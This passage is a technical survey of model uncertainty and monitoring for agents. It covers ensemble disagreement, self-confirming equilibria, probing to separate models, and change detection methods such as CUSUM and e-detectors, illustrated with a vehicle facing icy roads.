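Disagreement among models can also become uninformative about their error when the actions change. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five networks that predicted image features for a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 under the actions of a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, under random actions. In a further test, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data. An agent that changes its policy during deployment could lose this warning signal even if its models stay the same.

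### How training determines disagreement

More training can make disagreement less informative. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that can be put in terms of roads. Suppose designers train networks on many simulated regions, half with a 0.1 chance of slipping on ice and half with a 0.9 chance. The networks have to predict slips on ice from records of dry roads, which contain no information about the kind of region. The best prediction is always 0.5, so well-trained networks all converge on it and their disagreement disappears.

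The uncertainty remains. Learning which kind of region this is would improve each prediction by 0.368 nats on average, but more dry-road records can't provide that information. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty, half the members would predict 0.1 and half 0.9. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks in an experiment with these probabilities. Disagreement within the ensembles fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats late in training.

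That theorem applies when training leads every network to the same predictor. Young also analyses the opposite case, linear models with more parameters than data points, which can fit the data perfectly in many ways. If their starting weights are random with standard deviation a, the variance of their predictions for an input x is

a²‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x about which the training data contain no information. Doubling a quadruples this measure of disagreement, although the designers have learned nothing new. Under a Bayesian prior with standard deviation τ on the true weights, the correct variance would be τ²‖Px‖². In this simple case, disagreement ranks inputs perfectly but has the right size only if a happens to equal τ.

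Real ensembles lie between these two cases. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that an ensemble's diversity also depends on the learning rate, the regularisation and whether each member trains on a different sample of the data. Designers usually choose these settings without considering diversity, so there is little reason to expect the members to disagree by the right amount.

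### What disagreement is good for

Ranking is still useful, for example when an agent must choose which of several plans to trust. In 2021, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several uncertainty penalties with true model error. The plain variance of the ensemble's predictions followed the error most closely in a simulated hopping task. Using this variance as the penalty often worked better than using the original MOPO and MOReL penalties.

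Vakalis found that disagreement also ranked errors in two other families of world models, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data had improved the ranking in the first family, but the same formula made it slightly worse in the other two, so disagreement alone was the safer default.

In Zerhoudi's survey simulations, disagreement among models was better at identifying wrong predictions of the difference between two countries (an AUC of 0.87) than wrong predictions for a single country (0.71). An error that is the same in both countries cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. This cancellation helps an agent that only needs to know which of two roads is more slippery, but not one that has to decide how early to brake, which depends on the chance of slipping itself.

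More diverse members can help in two ways. Rearranging the decomposition shows that the squared error of the mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. If two ensembles have the same average error, the one whose members disagree more therefore has the more accurate mean. Members that use different data, sensors or architectures are also less likely to share an error.

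Suppose the vehicle adds a sixth model that receives the road temperature and predicts a slip chance of 0.40 in frost. The standard deviation of the predictions on a frosty road rises from 0.007 to 0.079, so the vehicle can react before its first slip, which no test based on slips would allow. But the new model also adds the true slip chance to the uncertainty set, so a pessimistic policy would already account for it. Disagreement gives a good warning here because at least one model is right, but it gives no warning when every model is wrong in the same way.

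### Why outcomes can reveal a shared error

Suppose the vehicle still has only its original five models and records 20 slips in 50 steps on ice. The models disagree exactly as much as they did before the drive, because the calculation of disagreement doesn't use the slips. If a gambler bets on a slip probability of 0.40 in a separate game against each model, the smallest wealth is now 187, in the game against the model that predicts 0.20. Comparing the models' predictions with the recorded slips can reveal an error that all five share, because the slips come from the road and not from the models.

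Designers can use observed outcomes to correct the amount of disagreement among models, but the correction is reliable only under the conditions in which they collected those outcomes. Heiss and colleagues fit two constants to held-out data, one to scale each member's own estimate of noise and the other to scale the differences between members. On text classification, this reduced average surprise by up to 15 per cent compared with existing calibration methods. For the vehicle, the spread might already be the right size on held-out data from summer roads, but on ice it would be too small by a factor of about 30, which designers could not discover from summer data.

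*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates can be trusted locally if they have passed a strict form of calibration. It also proves that the spread of such a model cannot encode its bias. Calibration relates predictions to outcomes, so when conditions change, only new outcomes can show whether the model is still calibrated.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating estimates such as disagreement as a lower bound on the models' epistemic uncertainty. They also mention training a second model to predict the first one's errors. The second model can account for bias because it is trained on outcomes, but like the detectors based on prediction error, it may fail in conditions unlike those in its training data.

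A monitor that tests the models during deployment avoids this dependence on old data, but it can't test a prediction until the outcome is known. It also gets data only on the outcomes of actions the agent takes, and a cautious vehicle may avoid the roads where its models would fail.

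## What if caution keeps the agent away from the evidence?

Suppose the vehicle can reach its depot by a valley road or by a hill road 20 steps long. The hill road is 3 minutes faster without slips, but each slip adds one minute. The vehicle's models describe the valley road correctly but give the hill road a slip chance between 0.05 and 0.20, when the true chance is 0.40. Under the worst model, the vehicle would slip four times on average on the hill road and arrive a minute later than by the valley road, so under a pessimistic policy it always takes the valley road. It therefore collects no observations from the hill road, the only place where its models are wrong.

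### Why no test can find the error

One of the vehicle's models exactly describes a second environment, identical to the true one except that the slip chance on the hill is 0.20. The probability of a record depends only on the chances of the transitions the vehicle takes, so if the vehicle stays in the valley, any given record is equally likely in both environments. A monitor that reads the record therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both. In the second environment that probability is at most α, because a model in the set is true there. It is therefore also at most α in the true environment, whatever the test and however long the vehicle drives.

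If the vehicle does sometimes use the hill road, the time to an alarm depends on how many steps it spends there. As in the bridge example, if closures of the valley road force it onto the hill for one step in fifty, an alarm at α = 0.01 takes about 2,200 steps instead of 44. At one step in a thousand, it takes about 44,000. If the vehicle's visits become rarer over time, so that it is on the hill at step t with probability 1/t, it needs roughly 10¹⁹ steps to collect 44 observations.

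A less cautious vehicle can have the same problem. Suppose it gives its four models equal weight and minimises its expected travel time. It expects 2.5 slips on the hill, so it takes the hill road and slips eight times. Updating raises its expected slip chance from 0.125 to 0.19, or 3.8 slips per crossing, so it uses the valley from then on. By then, a bet on 0.40 against 0.20 has multiplied the gambler's money by 8. The alarm threshold is 100, which the bet never reaches because the vehicle no longer takes the hill road.

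### Beliefs that behaviour never tests

Game theorists call this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what would happen after other moves can be wrong, and no player ever observes anything that contradicts them.

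The definition also applies to a single agent. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a player repeatedly bets on the colour of the next ball from an urn and learns only whether the bet won. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. A player who always bets on green wins 7 times in 18, which is better than one in three. If she also thinks it likely enough that green is the most common colour, she will keep betting on it, although black would win half the time. Even if she tries black at first, a run of bad luck can lead her to stop betting on it.

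This player's beliefs may well include the true urn. Suppose instead that they are misspecified because none of her models has more than 30 black balls. An urn with 35 green, 30 black and 25 yellow balls still fits her wins and losses perfectly, so no test based on those results can reject the set. If she bet on black, the evidence against the set would grow by 0.059 nats per draw, and an alarm at α = 0.01 would take about 78 draws.

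Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to agents whose models may also be wrong about the outcomes they do observe. For a single agent, a strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given the agent's belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the models θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) · KL(Q_x, Q_θ,x).

Here σ(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x, Q_x is the true distribution of the action's outcome, and Q_θ,x is its distribution under the model. An action that the agent never takes has σ(x) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still count as a best fit. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

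In their example, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Sales average 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, and vary randomly around those averages with variance 1. In each of the monopolist's models, average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, so it is outside the set.

If the monopolist always charged the same price, whether 2 or 10, some model would fit the sales perfectly and the error would stay hidden. At a price of 2, the model with a = 40 and b = 3 fits perfectly, but it predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10. That would bring in revenue of 100, compared with 68 at a price of 2, so the monopolist would raise the price. Every model that fits the sales at a price of 10 predicts more revenue at a price of 2, so the monopolist would lower it again. In the only equilibrium,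 the monopolist charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which gives the same predicted revenue at both prices.

At that equilibrium K is about 0.52 nats per period, so the data contradict every model, even though updating has settled on one. A monitor could detect this, but only after the monopolist has charged 10, which takes 36 periods on average. The first sale at that price is usually enough for an alarm at α = 0.01. By contrast, when some model in the set makes K zero, as in the urn and on the valley road, a monitor has nothing to detect.

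Comparing the agent's model with rivals doesn't solve this either. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) analyses an agent that switches to a rival model whenever the rival predicts its record better by more than a fixed factor. In one example, the agent drops its model, returns to it a period later, and then, with positive probability, repeats a single action forever. That action's outcomes fit the model, so no rival ever predicts the record better by enough to replace it.

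### Why worst-case planning makes this more common

An agent that plans for the worst case can keep making choices that no Bayesian would. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a player who can take a sure payment of, say, 1.25, or guess an opponent's choice of heads or tails in one of two games. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. The high-stakes game pays 4 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one.

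A player who assigns a probability to heads never takes the sure payment of 1.25, because the better of the two guesses is worth at least 1.5 in the low-stakes game and at least 2 in the other. A player who considers only the worst case values the games at 1 and 0, and so takes the payment. That player learns nothing about how opponents play, so the worst case looks just as bad next time. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to uncertainty about the model.

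The example assumes that players do not randomise. A player who guesses by coin toss in the high-stakes game earns 2 on average against any opponent, so a planner that considers random policies would avoid this trap. Randomising would not help the vehicle, which faces the same worst model on the hill however it decides to go there.

Caution also affects how an agent learns before its behaviour settles. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, argue that aversion to model uncertainty tends to stifle experimentation and makes an agent more likely to get stuck, even under conditions where it does not change the set of equilibrium actions. But caution does not always reduce learning. Auster, Che and Mierendorff, in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study a worst-case decision maker who gathers information before an irreversible choice.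 Compared with a Bayesian, such an agent tends to gather too much information when uncertainty is modest, but may stop too early when it is high. Gathering information carries no physical risk in that problem, which may be why caution can favour it.

### Which hidden errors matter

The error about the hill is harmless as long as the vehicle stays in the valley. Crossing the hill would save 3 minutes but lose 8 to slips, so the valley road is the right choice even though the hill is worse than the models predict.

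If the true slip chance on the hill were 0.01, the error would reduce only the vehicle's reward, by adding 2.8 minutes to every trip, and the safety guarantee would still hold. Errors of this kind can last a long time. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that acting on a false belief produces the data that refute it, which doesn't happen when the belief prevents the action.

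In their example, an agency advises two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the agency's data, average welfare is therefore 3.3 per country with a monopoly and zero without. If both countries refused, the investor would stay in both, and welfare would be 4 in each. But even if each country independently refused 10 per cent of the time, both would refuse only 1 per cent of the time. Occasional departures from the usual policy may therefore test the wrong thing, because they usually change only one action, while the error is about a combination of actions.

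The error becomes dangerous when outside events take the vehicle onto the hill, such as a landslide that closes the valley road or a new task that starts at a house on the hill. Suppose four slips in a row put the vehicle in a ditch. Its models put the chance of this at no more than 2 per cent per crossing, but the true chance is 25 per cent. The pessimistic policy would accept the crossing because it relies on the lower figure.

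The fallback policy can cause the same problem. If the vehicle responds to every alarm by driving to a refuge on the hill, an alarm about a faulty brake sends it onto the ice. Agents rarely use their fallbacks, so they have little evidence about the transitions those fallbacks depend on.

### Giving up reward for faster detection

An agent can also take actions to test its models. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) studies this for an MDP that changes from one known model to another at an unknown time. The best detector's delay is inversely proportional to the evidence each step provides, apart from a constant that reflects prior knowledge of when the change might come. The evidence depends on the policy, and the policy that earns the most reward may provide very little.

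One solution sets two thresholds, B and a higher one A, for a running measure of evidence that the change has happened. Below B, the agent follows the best policy for the old model. Between B and A, it probes by choosing the action for which the two models' predictions have the largest KL divergence, and it returns to the old policy if the evidence falls below B again. Above A, it adopts the best policy for the new model. Setting B equal to A removes the probing stage and leaves a passive detector.

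They tested this on a simulated warehouse in which the pattern of demand changes. These results are for a cost of 200 per unit of lost demand, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Largest possible stock | Evidence per step, old policy | Evidence per step, best policy for detection | Cost if the agent knew when the change came | Cost, passive detector | Cost, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.56 | 8.45 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 |
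| 10 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 |

In the larger warehouse, probing removed 43 per cent of the extra cost of not knowing when the change happened, and in the smaller one it removed 38 per cent. Probing also did slightly better in the larger warehouse than a planner that treats the current model as a hidden state, which needs more computation and had a cost of 5,144.

Probing isn't always worthwhile. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change in the Transition Kernel* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) used a passive detector whose threshold depends on the current state. On a similar warehouse problem, its cost was within about 3.4 per cent of that of a controller that observes the change directly. One likely reason is that the study gave later costs more weight, so a short detection delay accounted for less of the total.

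Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, looked for the policy that detects a change fastest when the agent knows neither model and monitors only its rewards. For the warehouse, they found that this policy keeps the stock full at all times. Sales cannot exceed the stock, so a nearly empty warehouse hides a rise in demand. If average demand doubles from two units a day to four, for example, the agent gains only 0.09 nats of evidence a day from sales when the warehouse starts each day with one unit, but 0.67 when it starts with five.

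In Chen and colleagues' simulations of this change, detection took an average of 19 days with a full warehouse and 175 with the policy that earned the most before the change. The full warehouse's advantage depended heavily on the detector's settings and on the kind of change. When demand fell from three units to one, the delays were 49 and 165 days with one setting but 17.5 and 22 with another.

Both studies choose thresholds for a warehouse, where a false alarm only costs money. An agent that needs a fixed α can combine probing with a betting monitor, because the monitor's guarantee holds under any policy, including one that reacts to the monitor's readings. The agent could start probing when the monitor's wealth reaches 5 and still raise the alarm at 100.

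Two-threshold probing would not help the vehicle in the valley, however, because it begins only when the usual policy has produced some evidence, and on the valley road the wealth never moves from 1. To find such an error, the vehicle has to probe on a schedule, even with no prior evidence. One hill crossing in every 1,000 steps gives the same one step in fifty as before, so the delay is about 2,200 steps.

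An experimentation schedule should also not taper off if the environment can change. Fudenberg and Levine note that the value of experimenting falls to zero for an agent that believes its world is stationary, but that periodic shifts make experimenting worthwhile indefinitely.

Choosing what to probe is harder without a known rival model. When there is a set of possible new models, Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action that maximizes the smallest divergence between the old model and any model in the set, but they report no results for this method. A simpler rule is to choose the action the agent has tried least often.

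### Inputs that separate models

Fault-diagnosis engineers design probes for models with hard limits. While the vehicle coasts, its speed readings give no information about its brakes. Over three steps of braking, the reading falls by at least 5 m/s under the normal models and by at most 4 m/s on ice. Braking for three steps is therefore a separating input, which *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) defines as an input sequence for which no two models allow the same output. At most one model can then fit the observed output, and if the reading falls by 4.5 m/s, none does, so the true dynamics are outside the list.

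Harirchi and Ozay's limit on the delay has to hold for every input the agent might choose, while a separating input only has to distinguish the models when the agent applies it. A separating input can therefore exist even when there is no such limit, as with the heating valve whose fault was invisible until the pump came on. But an input that separates the listed models from one another may not expose an unlisted one. For example, brakes with an unknown fault might still reduce the reading by 5.5 m/s, which fits the normal models.

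Other methods differ in how they combine the probe and the measurement. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) applies an input, returns it to zero, and then identifies the model only from the response that follows. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) chooses the input together with the observer gain, which sets how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate of the machine's state. Earlier methods chose them separately.

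### Judging a probe by the models it tests

An agent has to decide whether a probe is safe before trying it, and the obvious way is to use its models to predict the outcome. The vehicle's models predict that a hill crossing will cause a delay of one minute at worst, with a 2 per cent chance of ending in the ditch. The actual delay averages five minutes, and the actual chance of ending in the ditch is 25 per cent. The models are least reliable for the probes that would reveal the most. Adding a safety margin helps only if the designers know roughly how wrong the models could be.

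The agent can make its probes small or reversible. Evidence adds up over separate steps, but some kinds of harm require several bad outcomes together. If the vehicle stops after every third step on the hill, it can never slip four times in a row, and 15 such stretches still provide 45 observations. This assumes that harm takes four consecutive slips and that the vehicle can stop on ice. The results may also not carry over to normal driving, since a vehicle that creeps along may hardly slip at all. Battigalli and colleagues (2022) describe the same dilemma in economic policy, where large experiments can be extremely costly and small ones may reveal little about the full-scale policy.

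A simulator can show whether a probe would distinguish the models, and one built from different data might show that the probe is dangerous. But simulated slips come from another model, so they are not evidence about the hill. An external sensor is more useful where one exists. Chen and colleagues note that sensors can often detect changes in weather or friction directly. A vehicle that can measure the hill road's temperature from the valley could infer that the road is icy without driving there, provided someone has established how temperature relates to slipping.

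Supervised trials produce real outcomes. A human could drive the vehicle over the hill, or sit in it ready to take over, and the monitor could use the record as if the vehicle had chosen to go, because the policy cancels from the likelihood ratio. The supervisor, instead of the models, judges whether the drive is safe, and may know about the ice. That knowledge can also bias the record. If the supervisor drives only on days when the hill looks dry, the trials will underestimate the chance of slipping on other days.

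Sharing data between agents can shorten the delay without extra risk to any one of them. If fifty vehicles share their records and each spends one step in fifty on the hill, together they collect one hill observation per step on average, and the alarm again takes about 44 steps. This works only if the vehicles face the same conditions and at least some of them use the hill road. If all fifty followed the same pessimistic policy, they would all take the valley road and have no hill observations to share.

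## Can slow change escape detection?

A road can also ice over gradually. If the slip chance rises from 0.20 by a tiny amount at each step, the evidence against the set is close to zero at first and builds slowly. Most change-detection theory concerns abrupt changes, but engineers often apply the resulting monitors to gradual ones.

### CUSUM

The best-known monitor of this kind is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For the vehicle, it adds up the evidence for a slip chance of 0.40 against 0.20 and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

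W_n = max(W_{n−1} + ℓ_n, 0).

Here ℓ_n is 0.693 nats if the wheel slips at step n and −0.288 nats if it does not. The alarm goes off when W_n reaches a threshold b. Starting from W = 0, a slip raises W to 0.69, a step without a slip lowers it to 0.41, and another slip raises it to 1.10. Four steps without a slip then bring it back to 0.

On the good road, where the slip chance is 0.20, W falls by an average of 0.092 nats per step whenever it is above zero, so it stays low. On ice it rises by an average of 0.105 nats per step. Because W resets to zero instead of going negative, losses from the good road don't build up, and CUSUM reacts as fast after 10,000 good steps as after ten.

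Each reset also gives CUSUM a new chance to raise a false alarm. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) points out that a false alarm is certain eventually, so designers limit the rate of false alarms instead of their probability. They usually do this through the average run length, the expected number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of b nats guarantees an average run length of at least e^b. For b = 4.6, the guaranteed minimum is 100 steps, but the actual average for a slip chance of 0.20 is roughly 1,600.

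*Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019) notes that the detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. A threshold of 13.8 nats guarantees an average of at least a million steps between false alarms, or 28 hours at ten steps a second. At that threshold, the delay on ice is about 132 steps.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how short the delay can be for a given average run length. The delay depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor saw beforehand, so Lorden took the worst case over both. For long run lengths, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

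log(average run length) / D,

where D is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, recount that later work proved a slightly modified CUSUM exactly optimal for every run length.

In 1998, Tze Leung Lai proved the same lower bound for a milder measure of delay, which averages over what the monitor saw before the change. Lai's theory also covers dependent observations, such as those along a trajectory. If the average evidence per step converges to I nats, then under certain conditions I replaces D in the bound. For the vehicle whose models are wrong only on bridges, I is 0.0021, so an average run length of a million steps implies a delay of about 6,600 steps.

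*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* first fixes the detection delay that designers can accept, then minimises the frequency of false alarms for every possible pre-change distribution. This suits a vehicle when designers know how soon a change could lead to harm.

### What an average run length permits

Lorden's formula resembles the one for a betting monitor's minimum delay, but the two come with very different false-alarm guarantees. A betting monitor with a false-alarm probability of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm during a whole deployment, while Lorden's setting with an average run length of 100 allows one every 100 steps on average.

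The average run length also doesn't limit early false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm at the first step, and otherwise waits two million steps before raising one. Its average run length is about a million steps, but half of all deployments begin with a false alarm.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) introduced a measure of evidence, called an e-detector, that limits how often false alarms occur for whole sets of models. Suppose a gambler receives one new unit of money at every step and stakes everything on bets that are fair or unfavourable under every model in the set. If one of the models is true, the gambler's expected wealth after n steps is at most n. An e-detector satisfies the same limit at every stopping time, so its expected value is never more than the expected number of steps taken. If the alarm is raised when the e-detector reaches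 b, the average run length, which is the expected number of steps before a false alarm, is at least b.

For a single bet with payoff L_n at step n, the gambler's wealth is

M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1).

If L_n is the payoff of the bet on 0.40 against 0.20, the guarantee covers the vehicle's whole interval. Replacing M_{n−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{n−1} and 1 gives CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over CUSUM if both use the same threshold, because the sum raises the alarm at least as early. If no single bet can make money against the set, an e-detector can add up e-processes started at successive steps.

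One test of the method used the basketball results of the Cleveland Cavaliers from 2010 to 2018. The set contained every process in which the team lost by at least one point on average and no game's margin exceeded 80 points. With the average time to a false alarm set to at least 1,000 games, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that an e-detector with threshold b raises a false alarm in its first t steps with probability at most t/b. A threshold of a million keeps that probability to at most 1 per cent for a drive of 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. The alarm sounds about 132 steps after ice begins, however late in the drive that is. If the length of the drive is known, an e-detector can therefore give a stated limit on the false-alarm probability without the delay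 growing logarithmically, as it does with restarted bets.

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that Lorden's bound holds for any set of models if D is the smallest divergence from the new distribution to any of them. As in the argument about late shifts, the proof starts the change in a period when the monitor is very unlikely to raise a false alarm. The paper also gives a detector that achieves the bound when observations lie in a fixed range and the models limit only their mean. This includes the vehicle's slips, whose mean the models limit to at most 0.20.

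### Changes between unknown models

An e-detector for the vehicle's interval does not react to a rise from 0.05 to 0.20, although that rise contradicts every fixed model in the set. Saha and Ramdas (2026) developed a detector for changes between any two members of a set when neither is known in advance, in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. At each step, it starts a new bet against every candidate model and adds up the wealth from the bets against each one. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these totals crosses the threshold. If the bets are weighted so that the initial stakes add up to at most 1, the detector bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm instead of the average run length.

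One of their examples is a two-state Markov chain, which can describe slips that occur in clusters. Each candidate is a pair of probabilities, one for a slip after a step without a slip and one for a slip after another slip. The detector estimates both probabilities from its counts, as Shekhar's predictor does, and bets on them against every candidate pair.

Suppose the vehicle's slips are independent at first, with a chance of 0.20 per step, and then start to bunch, with a chance of 0.60 after a slip and 0.10 otherwise. In the long run the vehicle still slips on one step in five, but the evidence of a change grows by 0.106 nats per step, about as fast as the evidence for ice. Saha and Ramdas prove that when the average run length is large, the detection delay is at most about log(average run length)/0.106, provided the change comes late enough for the detector to have learned the earlier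 pattern.

An early change may be impossible to detect, because the observations could also be explained by the new behaviour having been there from the start. Suppose the set includes slip chances of 0.05 and 0.40, and the road changes from the first to the second after five steps. By the paper's bound, any monitor with α = 0.01 has at most about a 51 per cent chance of ever raising an alarm. This problem does not arise with the vehicle's original interval, regardless of when the ice begins, because that interval excludes 0.40.

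### How far a drift gets before an alarm

Now let the slip chance start at 0.20, the edge of the vehicle's interval, and rise by r per step. After t steps it exceeds 0.20 by rt. A small excess x provides about x²/0.32 nats of evidence per step, so the total after t steps is about

1.04 · r² · t³.

An ideal test is given the drift's starting time and its slope r, the change in slip chance per step, so it always uses the correct slip chance. At α = 0.01, it raises the alarm when the total evidence reaches about 4.6 nats, after roughly (4.4/r²)^(1/3) steps. The table compares this with a sudden change to 0.40. Extra slips are those beyond the number expected at a constant slip chance of 0.20.

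| Change in slip chance | Steps to alarm | Slip chance at alarm | Extra slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to 0.40 | 44 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 0.0001 per step | 760 | 0.276 | 29 |
| 0.00001 per step | 3,500 | 0.235 | 62 |
| 0.000001 per step | 16,400 | 0.216 | 135 |

The ideal test catches a slower drift at a smaller deviation, but after more extra slips. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, the excess at the alarm is ten times smaller, but the test takes 100 times as long and the vehicle has ten times as many extra slips. Whether this matters depends on the kind of harm. Tyre wear accumulates with every slip, so the slower drift causes more of it before the alarm. Falling into a ditch that takes four slips in a row is less likely at a slip probability of 0.235 than at 0.40.

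*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the general theory. It replaces the constant rate at which evidence accumulates with a growth function, the total KL divergence since the change began. For a steady drift, this function grows as the cube of time. Detection becomes very hard when the function grows only as the logarithm of time, which can happen if the environment gradually recovers.

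For example, suppose the slip chance jumps to 0.40 and then falls back towards 0.20, with an excess of 0.2/√t after t steps, so that it stays outside the set for ever. After a million steps, the vehicle has had about 400 extra slips, but the total evidence is only about 1.7 nats. A monitor with α = 0.01 has at most about a 53 per cent chance of raising an alarm by then, even if it was designed for this exact pattern.

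### Monitors that miss a drift

Real monitors often do much worse than the ideal test. CUSUM has a built-in allowance for deviation, which keeps W near zero on a good road. With a bet on 0.40, W rises on average only if the slip chance is above 0.29. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) warns that the detection delay becomes very long if the average step is still negative after the change.

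If the slip chance drifts up to 0.25 and stays there, CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 nats takes roughly 28,000 steps to raise an alarm, because it depends on a lucky run of slips. A bet on 0.25 would take about 1,900 steps.

A short window can delay detection of slow drift because it discards older evidence. If a monitor uses only the last 100 steps, the record does not contain 4.6 nats of evidence on average until the slip chance reaches about 0.33. A drift of 0.00001 per step takes 13,000 steps to reach that level and causes about 850 extra slips along the way. In a long window, old observations dilute the evidence of a sudden change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors of classifiers, where small windows may miss gradual changes and large windows may miss rapid ones.

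A drift can go completely undetected if the monitor's reference updates with the environment. Suppose the monitor compares the last 100 steps with the 100 before them. If the slip rate drifts by 0.00001 per step, the expected difference between the two windows is 0.001, however far the rate has drifted in total, while chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.06. A contaminated comparison sample in a conformal test causes a milder form of this problem.

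An agent's continued learning can also hide drift, as it can in conformal tests. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines how classifiers that replace parts of themselves can keep an outside monitor from detecting drift when both rely on the same errors.

### Experiments with gradual change

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (November 2026) tested a change detector on a predictor of radio interference. The detector found an abrupt step in interference within a few hundred samples, but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp or a slow shift in channel load. In two scenarios where only the load shifted, it missed the change in about a quarter of 100 runs. In other runs, the first alarm came only when another source of interference joined 5,000 samples later, so the detector had probably reacted to the new source instead of the original shift.

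In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated drift reduced a mental-health classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that watched only the inputs gave a reliable signal. They tested 22 features at every step, so sampling noise caused occasional alerts even before the drift began, and the alerts did not track the size of the drift.

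The same experiment tested a monitor that was given the correct answers. It worked when the answers came immediately, lagged by several drift steps when they came a week late, and never raised an alarm within the 20-step simulation when they came a month late. *What Changed?* (2026) found that detection was delayed by exactly as long as the answers were. It took 1,300 samples with immediate answers, 2,300 when they came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. In a vehicle, the length of the delay depends on the fault, since wheel slip can be measured immediately but brake wear may not be apparent for weeks.

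Benchmark scores can hide long detection delays. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) starts counting the permitted delay when a gradual drift ends, so any alarm during the drift counts as a success. This rule makes drifts of different lengths comparable but does not account for harm during the drift. If the vehicle's slip chance rose from 0.20 to 0.40 at 0.00001 per step, an alarm at the end of the drift would count as on time, even though it came after 20,000 steps and 2,000 extra slips.

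### Keeping a long memory

The simplest protection is to compare new observations with a fixed reference. The uncertainty set can serve as one, because its models' predictions stay the same however slowly the road changes. A fixed sample of old data also keeps slow drift from escaping detection, but it brings back the false alarms about changes that the set allows.

Some agents update the uncertainty set as they run. Suppose the vehicle re-centres its interval every 1,000 steps on the slip rate it has just observed. If the slip rate drifts by 0.00001 per step, the interval follows it closely, so the data may never contradict the interval. The vehicle plans for the current road, and its guarantee can still hold, but the guaranteed return keeps falling. To learn that the road has left the conditions they approved, the designers need a second monitor that tests the data against the original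 interval.

A monitor with a fixed reference still needs a rule for how far back to look. It could run eight windows, each twice as long as the last, from 100 steps to 12,800. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm during the drive, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 8 per cent. Dividing α equally among the windows keeps the total chance within α but raises each threshold by 2.1 nats, which adds about 20 steps to the detection delay on ice. For an ideal test of a slow drift, the same increase lengthens the delay by only 13 per cent.

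*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* uses a window that starts at the last detected change, so it is short just after an alarm and grows until the next one. The ADWIN method also adjusts its window, dropping older data when it detects a difference between older and newer observations. Neither method needs a single window length that suits every speed of drift. But both measure drift from a new starting point after each alarm, so they can't show how far the environment has moved in total unless the monitor also keeps the original reference.

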